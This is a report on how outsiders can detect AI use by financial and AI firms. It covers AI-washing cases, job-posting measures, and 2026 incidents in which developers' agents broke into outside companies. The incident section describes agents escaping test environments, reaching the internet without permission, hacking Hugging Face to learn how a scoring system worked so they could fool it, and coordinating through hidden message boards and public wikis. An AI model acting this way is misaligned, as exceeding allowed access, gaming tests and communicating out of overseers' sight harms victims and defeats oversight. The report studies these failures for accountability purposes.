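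Delphia made some of its claims in SEC filings as well as on its website. A language model that read those filings correctly would still have labelled Delphia an AI user, because the filings themselves were wrong. Some of Meng and Chen's 163 advisers could be false positives for the same reason. It is hard to estimate how many from two cases, since the SEC doesn't examine every adviser's claims and may settle only the clearest cases.

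Hedge funds may gain little by exaggerating their use of AI. Chen and colleagues found no evidence that investors put more money into funds that disclosed using AI but lacked good returns. But Delphia and Global Predictions marketed themselves to ordinary savers, who have less chance to question a manager about its methods.

Both cases were about whether the AI existed, which an examiner can check by asking to see it. A claim that a person approves every trade is harder to check, because the examiner would need records of what the system proposed, what the person changed, and how long each approval took. An adviser might also overstate its AI to clients while understating the AI's independence to its supervisor. The supervisor could look for this with little effort by comparing the firm's advertisements with its survey answers.

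## Do job advertisements and staff records reveal AI use?

Firms may exaggerate their AI use in marketing to win clients, but they have less reason to do so in job advertisements, because misdescribing a job attracts the wrong applicants. Researchers can buy job advertisements by the million, and online career profiles show who took the jobs. Both sources mainly show which firms employ people who can build AI, which was a reasonable guide to AI use until firms could easily buy finished systems.

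### From advertisements to an AI ratio

Zhang (2024), in *Do Mutual Funds Benefit from the Adoption of AI Technology?*, measured AI hiring at US mutual fund companies using 5.3 million of their job postings from 2010 to 2022. The postings came from Burning Glass (now Lightcast), which collects advertisements from about 40,000 job boards and company websites. Chen and colleagues relied instead on funds' descriptions of their own strategies.

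The method starts by scoring skills. Artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision are the core AI skills. Every other skill gets a score based on how often it appears alongside them:

Skill score = postings that ask for the skill and also mention a core AI skill / all postings that ask for the skill

Python scores 0.19, for example, and regulatory compliance scores 0.02. A posting's score is the average of the scores for the skills it lists. A posting that lists machine learning (1), algorithms (0.29), Python (0.19), statistics (0.15) and equities (0.02) would score 0.33.

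Scores can be badly wrong when a posting lists few skills. A bank's advertisement for an "ML Default Support Specialist", where "ML" probably stood for mortgage loans, received the maximum score of 1.00 because machine learning was the only skill in its record.

Zhang used GPT-4 to filter out such mistakes. It used job titles to remove postings outside asset management, including the one above, which left 1.85 million. Zhang then dropped postings that scored below 0.07, which left 70,134. Finally, GPT-4 rated the remaining titles on a four-step scale, from "strongly AI related", which counts as one AI job, to "not AI related", which counts as zero. It rated about a quarter as not AI related.

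Since advertisements show hiring rather than headcount, Zhang estimated each company's AI staff from one quarter to the next:

AI staff = last quarter's AI staff × (1 − leaving rate) + new AI postings × fill rate

Suppose a company has 50 AI staff and advertises 20 more AI jobs. If 8% of staff leave and firms fill 60% of vacancies, its estimated AI staff at the end of the quarter is 50 × 0.92 + 20 × 0.6 = 58. The AI ratio is this estimate divided by an estimate of all staff, calculated the same way. The leaving and fill rates are averages for the finance industry, so if the company filled none of its 20 vacancies, the estimate would still include 12 hires.

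The average AI ratio between 2017 and 2022 was 2.0%. Zhang gave each fund the ratio of the company that runs it, assuming that a central AI team serves all of a company's funds. Zhang then sorted the funds into five equal groups by AI ratio and found that the top group returned 2.89 percentage points a year more than the bottom group. Adjusting for the market and for the size, valuation and recent performance of the shares the funds held reduced the gap to 1.13 points.

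### How well does the ratio identify AI users?

Zhang's checks mostly test whether the method scores advertisements consistently. GPT-4's ratings correlate at 0.67 with the skill scores, and raising the cut-off from 0.07 to 0.09 barely changes the ratios. The funds with the highest ratios belong to AQR, a quantitative investor that Zhang describes as a leading adopter of AI. That is plausible, but AQR might also rank highly if the measure picked up conventional mathematical investing. Zhang also identified 19 AI-powered funds by searching prospectuses, but doesn't report whether the companies that run them had high AI ratios.

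The higher returns are some evidence that the ratio measures something real, but their size is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Mutual Funds in the Age of AI* (Zhang, 2024), started from the same number of postings and reported an average ratio of 1.4% and a return gap of 1.56 points. Later choices in the analysis therefore nearly doubled the gap.

A company's ranking can also depend on very few people. In the second half of 2022, the average ratio was 0.9% in the bottom group and 1.3% in the next one up, a difference of about four people in a company with 1,000 employees. Even the bottom group had some AI staff, so a company with a low rank may still use AI.

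Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, measure how closely funds' trades follow machine-learning signals. They report that data on the AI talent of fund employees support this measure. That is encouraging, though the staffing and trading measures may both wrongly flag the same conventional quantitative firms.

### What career profiles add

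A job advertisement shows that a firm wanted to hire someone, and an employee's career profile can show that it did. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) combined 180 million US job postings with about 535 million career profiles from around the world. They used the postings to find the 67 terms most closely associated with AI, then searched for these terms in each person's job titles and descriptions, patents, publications and awards. By this measure, AI workers rose from 0.04% of staff at US public companies in 2007 to 0.29% in 2018.

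They inspected large samples of the jobs by hand and confirmed that the highest-scoring postings had titles such as "Artificial Intelligence Engineer". They also found that the rank correlation between a firm's share of AI postings and its share of AI staff rose from 0.27 in 2010 to 0.48 in 2018.

Babina and colleagues consider the two measures highly correlated. That is fair for studies of thousands of firms, but the correlation is too weak to reveal much about a single firm. If both measures followed bell curves, a firm in the top half by postings would have about a 67% chance of being in the top half by profiles, compared with 50% by chance. This is only a rough guide, because many firms have no AI staff and so real AI shares don't follow bell curves.

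Profiles fix some of the problems with postings. They don't count vacancies that a firm never filled, and they include staff who arrived when the firm bought another company. They can also reveal people hired through recruiters. About 35% of the postings named no employer, mostly because recruitment websites hide the client's name. A trading firm that hired only through such sites would seem to have no AI vacancies.

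People can be slow to update their profiles, so Babina and colleagues used their July 2021 snapshot only up to 2018. Someone who moves from conventional programming to AI within the same firm may never change their job title, and a trading firm may forbid staff to describe their work.

Job advertisements also leave the timing of AI use uncertain. Babina and colleagues found that firms grew faster only two to three years after investing in AI staff, so an advertisement may appear long before a working system does. It may also appear after the system is running, if the firm is hiring someone to maintain it.

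### When firms buy AI instead of building it

Zhang's data end in December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT. Until then, a fund that wanted AI usually needed people who could build it. Now a firm can have its existing programmers connect a bought model to its systems, or give staff access to one.

*The wittiest quant describes how AI is changing his job* (Davies, 2026) reports that Giuseppe Paleologo, head of quantitative research at the hedge fund Balyasny, posted on social media about using OpenAI's models to study crowding, the danger that many funds hold the same investments and try to sell them at once. Outsiders know about this use because he chose to write about it. Balyasny didn't need to advertise for anyone, since he already had his job.

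National figures suggest that most firms using AI don't mention it in job postings. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website, found that 5.7% of US firms had at least one posting that mentioned AI by November 2025. In a Census Bureau survey, around 17% of firms said they used AI by the end of that year. If the two samples are comparable, postings could have identified at most a third of AI users, even if every firm that mentioned AI used it. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) reports a narrower gap for 2025, with 5.5% of firms mentioning AI in postings and 10% reporting AI use in a survey. The survey figure comes from an older question that covered only AI used in producing goods or services.

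Counting any firm with at least one AI posting also favours large firms. In Indeed's data, half of the top 1% of firms by number of postings qualified, compared with 1.3% of the smallest third. Large firms may use more AI, but they also have more chances to mention it. If every posting had a 1% chance of mentioning AI, a firm with 10 postings would have about a 10% chance of qualifying, and a firm with 300 about 95%.

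Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used a language model to find advertisements for "GenAI integrators", people who implement or operate generative AI within a firm's work. Only 3.7% of about 281,000 firms had posted one by March 2025. After ChatGPT's release, mentions of AI in job descriptions on staff profiles rose much faster at these firms than at others, which suggests that, as a group, they did adopt generative AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that their method misses "silent" adoption, where employees use AI tools without any formal project, and they expect it to miss more adopters than it wrongly includes.

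Payments show more directly that a firm has bought AI. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, a company that handles business payments, and counts a firm as an adopter once it has paid AI suppliers at least $100 a month for three months in a row. By December 2025, 43.6% of the finance and insurance firms in the sample had done so. The sample probably over-represents firms keen on technology, and $100 a month could pay for a few chatbot subscriptions that have nothing to do with trading.

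In *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) use a commercial database of the IT products installed at each company site, which should also detect AI that firms buy. Babina (2026) argues in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that datasets on building AI and on outsourcing it measure different things and can lead to different conclusions. A lack of AI vacancies is now weak evidence that a firm doesn't use AI.

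### Does falling recruitment point to AI?

If AI agents do work that a firm would otherwise have hired people for, its AI use could grow while its job advertisements disappear. Finance shows signs of this. *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks are freezing hiring in some areas as they deploy more AI. *A bank appears to have fired 30%+ of its London equity research* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the German bank Berenberg cut about 30 people from an equity research team of roughly 100 in November 2026. A spokesperson linked changes in team structure to AI, but a bank that needs to save money may prefer to present its cuts as modernisation.

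The pattern isn't general. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo all use Rogo, a bought AI tool for financial modelling, yet graduate hiring has not fallen across the industry, according to Davies's *26-year-old JPMorgan analyst is now coming for Citi jobs*. Quantitative trading firms still compete fiercely for researchers. Davies's *Elite quant finance students are on $800k as AI labs want them* reports that new hires with doctorates in fields such as machine learning can ask for up to $800,000 in their first year. Hiring is therefore still a useful sign that a trading firm builds its own models, but it can't single out one firm if most of its rivals are recruiting the same people.

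Broader studies have reached different results on junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at adopting firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people. Kharazian and colleagues found that entry-level employment rose by 12% at the firms that spent most on AI per employee, and did not change significantly at firms that spent less. Both results could be right, because the firms differ in size. Firms that advertise for GenAI integrators tend to be large, while the heaviest spenders in the Ramp data averaged only 27 employees before adopting AI.

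A fall in hiring can also have other causes. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that junior postings fell more than senior ones in occupations exposed to AI, but that the gap opened in 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released. And even if AI reduces junior employment by 9% on average, ordinary variation in hiring would easily hide a change of that size at a single firm.

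Zhang's AI ratio could rise or fall as a company uses more AI. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 20 of them AI specialists, so its ratio is 2%. If it buys an AI system that replaces 200 other employees, the ratio rises to 2.5%. If it instead uses coding agents to replace 10 of the AI specialists, the ratio falls to about 1%.

### Reading one advertisement

A single detailed advertisement can reveal more than a ratio. For example, a trading firm that has never publicly mentioned AI might post the invented advertisement below. It mentions reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error.

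| Line | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Machine Learning Engineer, Futures Execution" | The firm wants machine learning in the team that places its futures orders | Whether it already uses any |
| "Train reinforcement-learning models to place and cancel orders" | A model will choose individual orders, probably too fast for anyone to approve them | Whether a person still decides what to buy and how much |
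| "Take models from research into production" | The firm intends to use the models in its business | When, and whether "production" means live trading or a screen that traders consult |
| "Strong Python and C++" | The engineer will write software | Nearly everything, since conventional trading programs need the same skills |
| "Use leading language models to analyse news" | The firm uses a bought or open model, or plans to | Whether the analysis goes to a trader or straight into the order system |
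| "Work with traders, who oversee every strategy" | People supervise the trading | Whether they approve each order or read a report at the end of the day |
| "Join the overnight on-call rota" | Some systems run while most staff are asleep | Whether any of those systems use AI |

The line about placing and cancelling orders is the best evidence of autonomy because it names actions the model will take. That line and the overnight rota make it fairly likely that the firm plans to run an autonomous AI system. They don't show that the firm has one, because the project may fail or the firm may never fill the job.

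The firm could easily have revealed less. If it had called the job "Quantitative Developer" and asked only for algorithms, Python, statistics and equities, the posting would still have scored 0.16 on Zhang's scale, well above the cut-off. But GPT-4 gives the final rating from the title alone, so it might well have classed the job as unrelated to AI. A firm that bought a finished trading agent might not have advertised a job.

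An outsider who found the advertisement could watch for a profile that mentions the same work, which would at least confirm the hire. A market regulator could ask the firm which algorithm identifier belongs to the new model, then check whether its pattern of cancelled orders changed after the engineer arrived.

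## What do accidents reveal about the systems behind them?

An accident can reveal an AI system that a firm already runs but has never mentioned, because the damage may appear in somebody else's records. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face worked out within days that the intruder was an autonomous AI system, but it didn't know whose until OpenAI found matching evidence in its own records.

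### The break-in as Hugging Face saw it

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and were active there until Monday 13 July. According to the security vendor Anzenna, the company's AI-based monitoring combined several weak signals into a correct warning but did not alert the staff on call. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that the agents were inside for about three days before Hugging Face detected them and that the company had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure.

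Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous agent system but says the company did not know which model powered it. The disclosure mentions a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an unrestricted open model as possibilities.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The models had left their test environment to look for material that would help them pass.

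### How Hugging Face could tell that it was an agent

Hugging Face later published a timeline that reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). That is an average of one action every 22 seconds. Like a very fast order on an exchange, this pace shows automation but does not show that AI was involved, because conventional attack programs can work much faster.

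The way the intruder adapted is more informative. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a set of timeline extracts collected by the link blogger skybrian, describes an intruder that switched to another route when Hugging Face blocked one, and returned to earlier leads. It worked from temporary computing environments and rebuilt its tools in each new one. A program with fixed rules would probably have stopped when blocked or kept trying the same thing.

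The intruder was also oddly wasteful. The Cloud Security Alliance said that the agents repeated actions, issued incoherent commands and went back to tasks they had already finished, according to Mexico Business News. Skilled people would rarely work like that for days. These are rough judgments of how well each explanation fits the traces:

| Trace | Program with fixed rules | Skilled people using scripts | AI agents |
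|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of actions in a few days | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| New approach after being blocked | Fits badly | Fits | Fits |
| Repeating finished work | Possible | Fits badly | Fits |
| Tools that resemble a known framework for AI agents | Fits badly | Possible, as a disguise | Fits |

The last trace may have been the most useful. In its first statement, Hugging Face said that the intruder's software appeared to build on a framework that security researchers use to run AI agents. Hugging Face works with AI every day, so it was well placed to recognise this. A furniture shop that found the same traces in its logs might have reported an ordinary attack by human hackers.

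Hugging Face needed AI to analyze the logs. It first gave them to commercial models, which refused to process them because they contained real attack commands. It then ran an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, and says it finished in hours what would usually take days. Much of the later reconstruction relied on the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face recovered from an outside machine the agents had used as a base.

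### Why it could not tell whose agent it was

The agents' outside base was an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and they used login credentials belonging to people who had nothing to do with the attack. An investigator who traced the connections back would have reached the customer and the credential owners first. Modal's reputation also suffered briefly. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face later updated its account to clarify that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure.

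Investigators could not identify the models from the agents' behaviour either. The main model in this attack was unreleased, so they could not run it for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, came out that month, but the version customers received had safeguards that the test version lacked.

The agents' choice of files was a better clue. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected to tests of AI hacking ability. A criminal would more likely have taken customer records or demanded a ransom. The choice suggests that someone was testing a model, but many AI developers, universities and security firms run such tests. It might even have cast suspicion on the people who maintain the test, but Hugging Face says in its timeline that they had no part in running it.

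### How the two companies matched their evidence

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had taken its data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. OpenAI says in its technical report that nothing at that point suggested a connection with Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. OpenAI warned Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face also said that its evidence showed the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

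Each of these matches would be weaker evidence alone. The agents had found some of the credentials exposed on the internet, where an unrelated attacker could also have found them. An attacker who wanted to frame OpenAI could have planted the server name. But it is very hard to think of an innocent reason why both companies would find the same credentials, the same storage account and the same server in their investigations.

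Hugging Face had the server name, so it might have identified OpenAI without help. Neither company has said when Hugging Face noticed the name. Even if Hugging Face had identified OpenAI, only OpenAI could confirm what the server was doing and which model was using it.

The timing of OpenAI's investigation also depended partly on luck. The alert on 19 July concerned actions that agents had taken against OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says those actions did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not acted against OpenAI's systems after 13 July, the investigation might have started much later.

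This case partly contradicts Kwon and Casper's claim that internal deployment gives outsiders no signals. A model that only a few OpenAI staff used left thousands of traces in another company's records. But the public learned which firm was responsible from the firm's own disclosure, one of the channels Kwon and Casper list.

### What only OpenAI could explain

OpenAI's description of the main model changed over five weeks. On 21 July, OpenAI called it a "pre-release model" even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, the company said it was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) named this prototype as mainly responsible for the incident. An outsider relying on the first statement would probably have expected the model to be released soon.

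The August report also revealed that OpenAI had missed earlier signs:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were meant to work separately left notes for each other. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the same hacking test and decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
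- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing two days later.

Nobody at Hugging Face could have known any of this. People at OpenAI had the relevant information in May, but the company says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. If asked in early July whether any of OpenAI's agents were out of control, an honest manager there might well have said no.

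Hugging Face's records were also a poor guide to the agents' purpose. The company inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They concluded that the agents could already produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

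The reviewers also counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack, whereas Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent". Hugging Face's evidence showed what happened on its servers, but the information about the number of agents and their motives came from inside OpenAI. SEBI faced the same limit with Jane Street's trades.

METR and Redwood examined only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI asked them to study, so the account of the missed signs in May and June rests on OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI had an incentive to present those signs as misunderstandings, although publishing them at all was embarrassing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, which may eventually provide a check on OpenAI's account.

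### Other developers search their own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, a rival AI developer, to look for similar accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing its hacking tests on 23 July and had found three accidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The model was supposed to have no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left it connected. The earliest case dated from April.

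Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its findings on 30 July. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so without Anthropic's review these accidents might never have been discovered. The agents targeted one of the three because it shared its name with a fictional company in the test, and they got into a database with several hundred rows of its production data.

The review also gives the total number of runs checked, which is rare. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that led to break-ins, or about 1 in 23,500. By contrast, the UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two tests, according to a list kept by the software developer Willison (2026). The institute had given its agents internet access on purpose. The two rates differ so much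 that neither is a sensible estimate for an ordinary firm that runs agents.

Meta's case, by contrast, became public through the press. On 5 August the technology news site The Information reported that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, citing people familiar with the matter (Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta then confirmed the break-in and told Fortune that it would publish a full account once it had all the facts (Osmonbekov, 2026, in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Meta blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular, an outside firm that tests models' hacking ability, and did not name the company its model had attacked.

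Google took even longer to disclose that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. It knew by July but disclosed the intrusions only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google said they did not warrant public disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped once it identified the companies as real.

Irregular also ran the tests behind the Anthropic and Google accidents and one of OpenAI's. A single supplier's mistakes could therefore account for several of these cases, so they are not independent evidence about how often AI developers lose control of their agents.

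### Traces that nobody can attribute

Some agents left traces in public for months. From May 2026, agents filled a dormant German wiki with messages that helped them share answers to a timed test. A moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up the pages as spam. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

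Four outside researchers published the case on 4 September. They had begun by asking broadly whether other AI agents had left evidence on the internet, and used an AI model to suggest kinds of websites where agents might be able to write. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported the same day that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI later acknowledged the case.

Volunteers then searched for more, using phrases and odd names the agents had reused. They found likely traces on at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. But Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they could not link most of these traces to any company. Many of the finds consist of only a few posts that nobody has independently confirmed, so some may be false positives.

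The volunteers' method is likely to favour agents that resemble the ones already found. An agent from another developer would probably use different names and phrases, so the search would miss it. If most confirmed cases turn out to be OpenAI's, that may partly be because the search began with OpenAI's agents.

### Knight Capital: a fault that everyone could see

In trading, too, outsiders can see an accident without being able to explain it. Knight Capital was a large US broker and market maker. On 1 August 2012, its software began sending large numbers of unintended orders when the New York market opened at 9:30. Within minutes, traders saw strange prices and volumes in about 150 stocks. Public market data did not show which firm was responsible, but Knight confirmed the same day that it had a technology problem, and on 2 August it put the loss at about $440 million.

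On 16 October 2013, more than 14 months after the accident, the SEC published an order explaining what had gone wrong. Knight had installed new code to handle orders for a New York Stock Exchange programme, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server.

The old function split a customer's large order into smaller ones. It was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not retested the function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the function kept trading after they were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

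Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

Knight's faulty software contained no AI, but observers could not have ruled out a learning system that had learned to trade disastrously from the public prices on 1 August alone. They could tell from the market almost at once that some program was trading in a way no sensible firm would choose. To learn that the cause was old code on one server, an investigator needed access to Knight's software, emails and staff.

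### Two Sigma: a weakness that the market did not show

Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager with about $60 billion, trades on the output of mathematical models. By March 2019, some employees knew that the firm did not adequately protect these models against unauthorised changes. The SEC later found that the firm waited until August 2023 to address the weakness.

Starting in November 2021, a researcher at Two Sigma changed more than a dozen of the firm's models without permission. The changes led the firm to make trades it would not otherwise have made, which earned some of its funds and client accounts over $400 million more and others about $165 million less. Two Sigma discovered the changes in August 2023, and the press reported them that October.

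On 16 January 2025, Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to settle with the SEC. It had already repaid the $165 million to the clients who lost out. The settlement also covered exit agreements that could have deterred former staff from reporting problems to the regulator. In September 2025, US prosecutors charged the former researcher with fraud, alleging that he had altered the models to increase his own pay.

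An outsider had little chance of spotting this. The $165 million shortfall was less than 0.3% of $60 billion and built up over 21 months. Hedge fund returns vary by more than that for ordinary reasons. The altered models also kept producing plausible trades, so an exchange or regulator reading the order records would have found no obviously wrong order.

A person caused this failure by changing models that the firm had not secured. An AI system whose behaviour drifted after retraining could cause similar losses, spread in small amounts over many trades. Sheng and colleagues' holdings test would help little, because it can't show whether trades match what the fund's managers intended.

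### How long the answers took

Each delay in the table runs from the start of the harmful event. Detection is when the firm or a victim noticed the event, attribution is when the public learned which firm was involved, and explanation is when somebody published a detailed account of the cause.

| Case | Start | Detection | Attribution | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 1 August 2012 | Minutes | Same day | 14 months |
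| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 2–3 days | 10 days | 6½ weeks |
| Anthropic's earliest case | April 2026 | About 3 months | About 3 months | About 3 months |
| Google | May 2026 | By July | About 4 months | Brief statement in September |
| Two Sigma | November 2021 | 21 months | About 23 months | 38 months |

Two Sigma's delay would be longer if measured from March 2019, when staff already knew about the weakness. Meta is not included because it has not said when its accident happened.

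Detection was fastest where the damage was large and sudden and appeared in someone else's records. Two Sigma's models shifted more money in total than Knight lost, but the problem took longer to detect because the gains and losses accumulated slowly and fell on different clients.

OpenAI took about a tenth as long to publish its own account of the Hugging Face break-in as a regulator took to publish one about Knight. A company can publish sooner because it already has the logs, but it also chooses what to include. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents.

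These delays are probably shorter than is typical, because the table can include only accidents that have come to light, and some accidents from 2026 or earlier may never do so.

### What incident databases miss

Several organisations collect reports of AI accidents so that researchers can count and compare them. The AI Incident Database, which started in 2020, lets anyone submit a published report of an accident. Its editors review submissions and group those about the same event under one entry. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find news articles about AI accidents and adds AI-generated summaries.

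Relying on news coverage makes these databases quick to update but limits their accuracy. The OECD's entries for the 2026 cases contain several mistakes. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (OECD, 2026) dates the wiki takeover to spring 2024, two years too early. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (OECD, 2026) is a separate entry for the same event and combines it with the attack on Hugging Face, although Fortune (2026) reports that researchers think different groups of agents were responsible.

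Meta's accident also has two entries. The summary in OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the other company's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes the accident as causing no damage. Counting entries would give four accidents instead of two. A careful researcher can merge duplicates by hand, but that takes time and requires reading the original articles.

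Missing accidents are a bigger problem than duplicates. To enter a database, an accident must pass through several stages, and the 2026 cases include failures at each:

- Somebody has to notice it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not.
- They have to realise that AI was involved. The wiki's moderator saw spam. Outside researchers reported only in September that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May.
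- Somebody has to make it public. Google knew about its three cases for about two months before a newspaper asked.

Losses at these stages compound. Suppose firms' AI systems cause 100 accidents in a year, and somebody notices half of them, recognises AI in half of those, and makes half of the remainder public. The databases would contain 12 or 13. These proportions are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but even if accidents had a fairly good chance of passing each stage, most would be missing from the databases.

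The dates in a database can also mislead. A chart of news reports would show a surge of AI agents breaking into companies between July and October 2026, but the surge partly reflects how hard people were searching. Several of the accidents happened in April and May, and became public later because OpenAI's announcement prompted other companies and outside researchers to look. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, announced in October that it had searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI agents, which appear to have begun on 12 May.

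Comparing companies by their number of entries is riskier still. Anthropic's entries exist because it reviewed its own tests and published what it found. A developer that ran the same tests but never reviewed them would have no such entries. Publicity also affects the count, since an accident at a famous AI company attracts far more reporters than one at a small trading firm. If a regulator ranked firms by their number of entries, it would penalise those that search and disclose, and discourage others from doing so.

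A confirmed entry is still strong evidence about the firm it names. Once OpenAI and Hugging Face had matched their records, there was little doubt that OpenAI ran autonomous agents in-house. The absence of an entry is much weaker evidence that a firm has no such system. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 trading firms have a hidden autonomous system. If one of the 20 has an accident this year that the public can trace to it, the other 19 are still among the 999 firms with no known accident. The chance that any one of those 999 firms has a hidden system is 1.9%, down from 2%.

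## What must AI developers tell governments about models they use in-house?

Most AI accidents probably never become public, so a government that waits for them will miss most hidden systems. It can instead require companies to report on the AI they use in-house. Four sets of rules now bear on this, and all of them target companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models:

| Rule | Regular report on internal use | Deadline for reporting an incident | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
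|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A general safety framework | 2–15 days, depending on severity | EU AI Office | In force, but it is unsettled how far it covers internal use |
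| White House accord | None | None | None | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December |

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

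A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months by default, but the developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

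All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
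- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Developers file both the summaries and the incident reports confidentially through an online portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review the incident reports, but the law has no procedure for checking the summaries. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose about managing these risks.

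California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident also breaks the law, but it doesn't face this fine.

The public learns much less than the state does. A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a new model, but the law defines deploying as making the model available to a third party. A company that used a frontier model in-house for six months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would not have to publish a report until the release.

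The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined details of the incidents it has reviewed. That report doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries, so the public may never see their contents.

### New York

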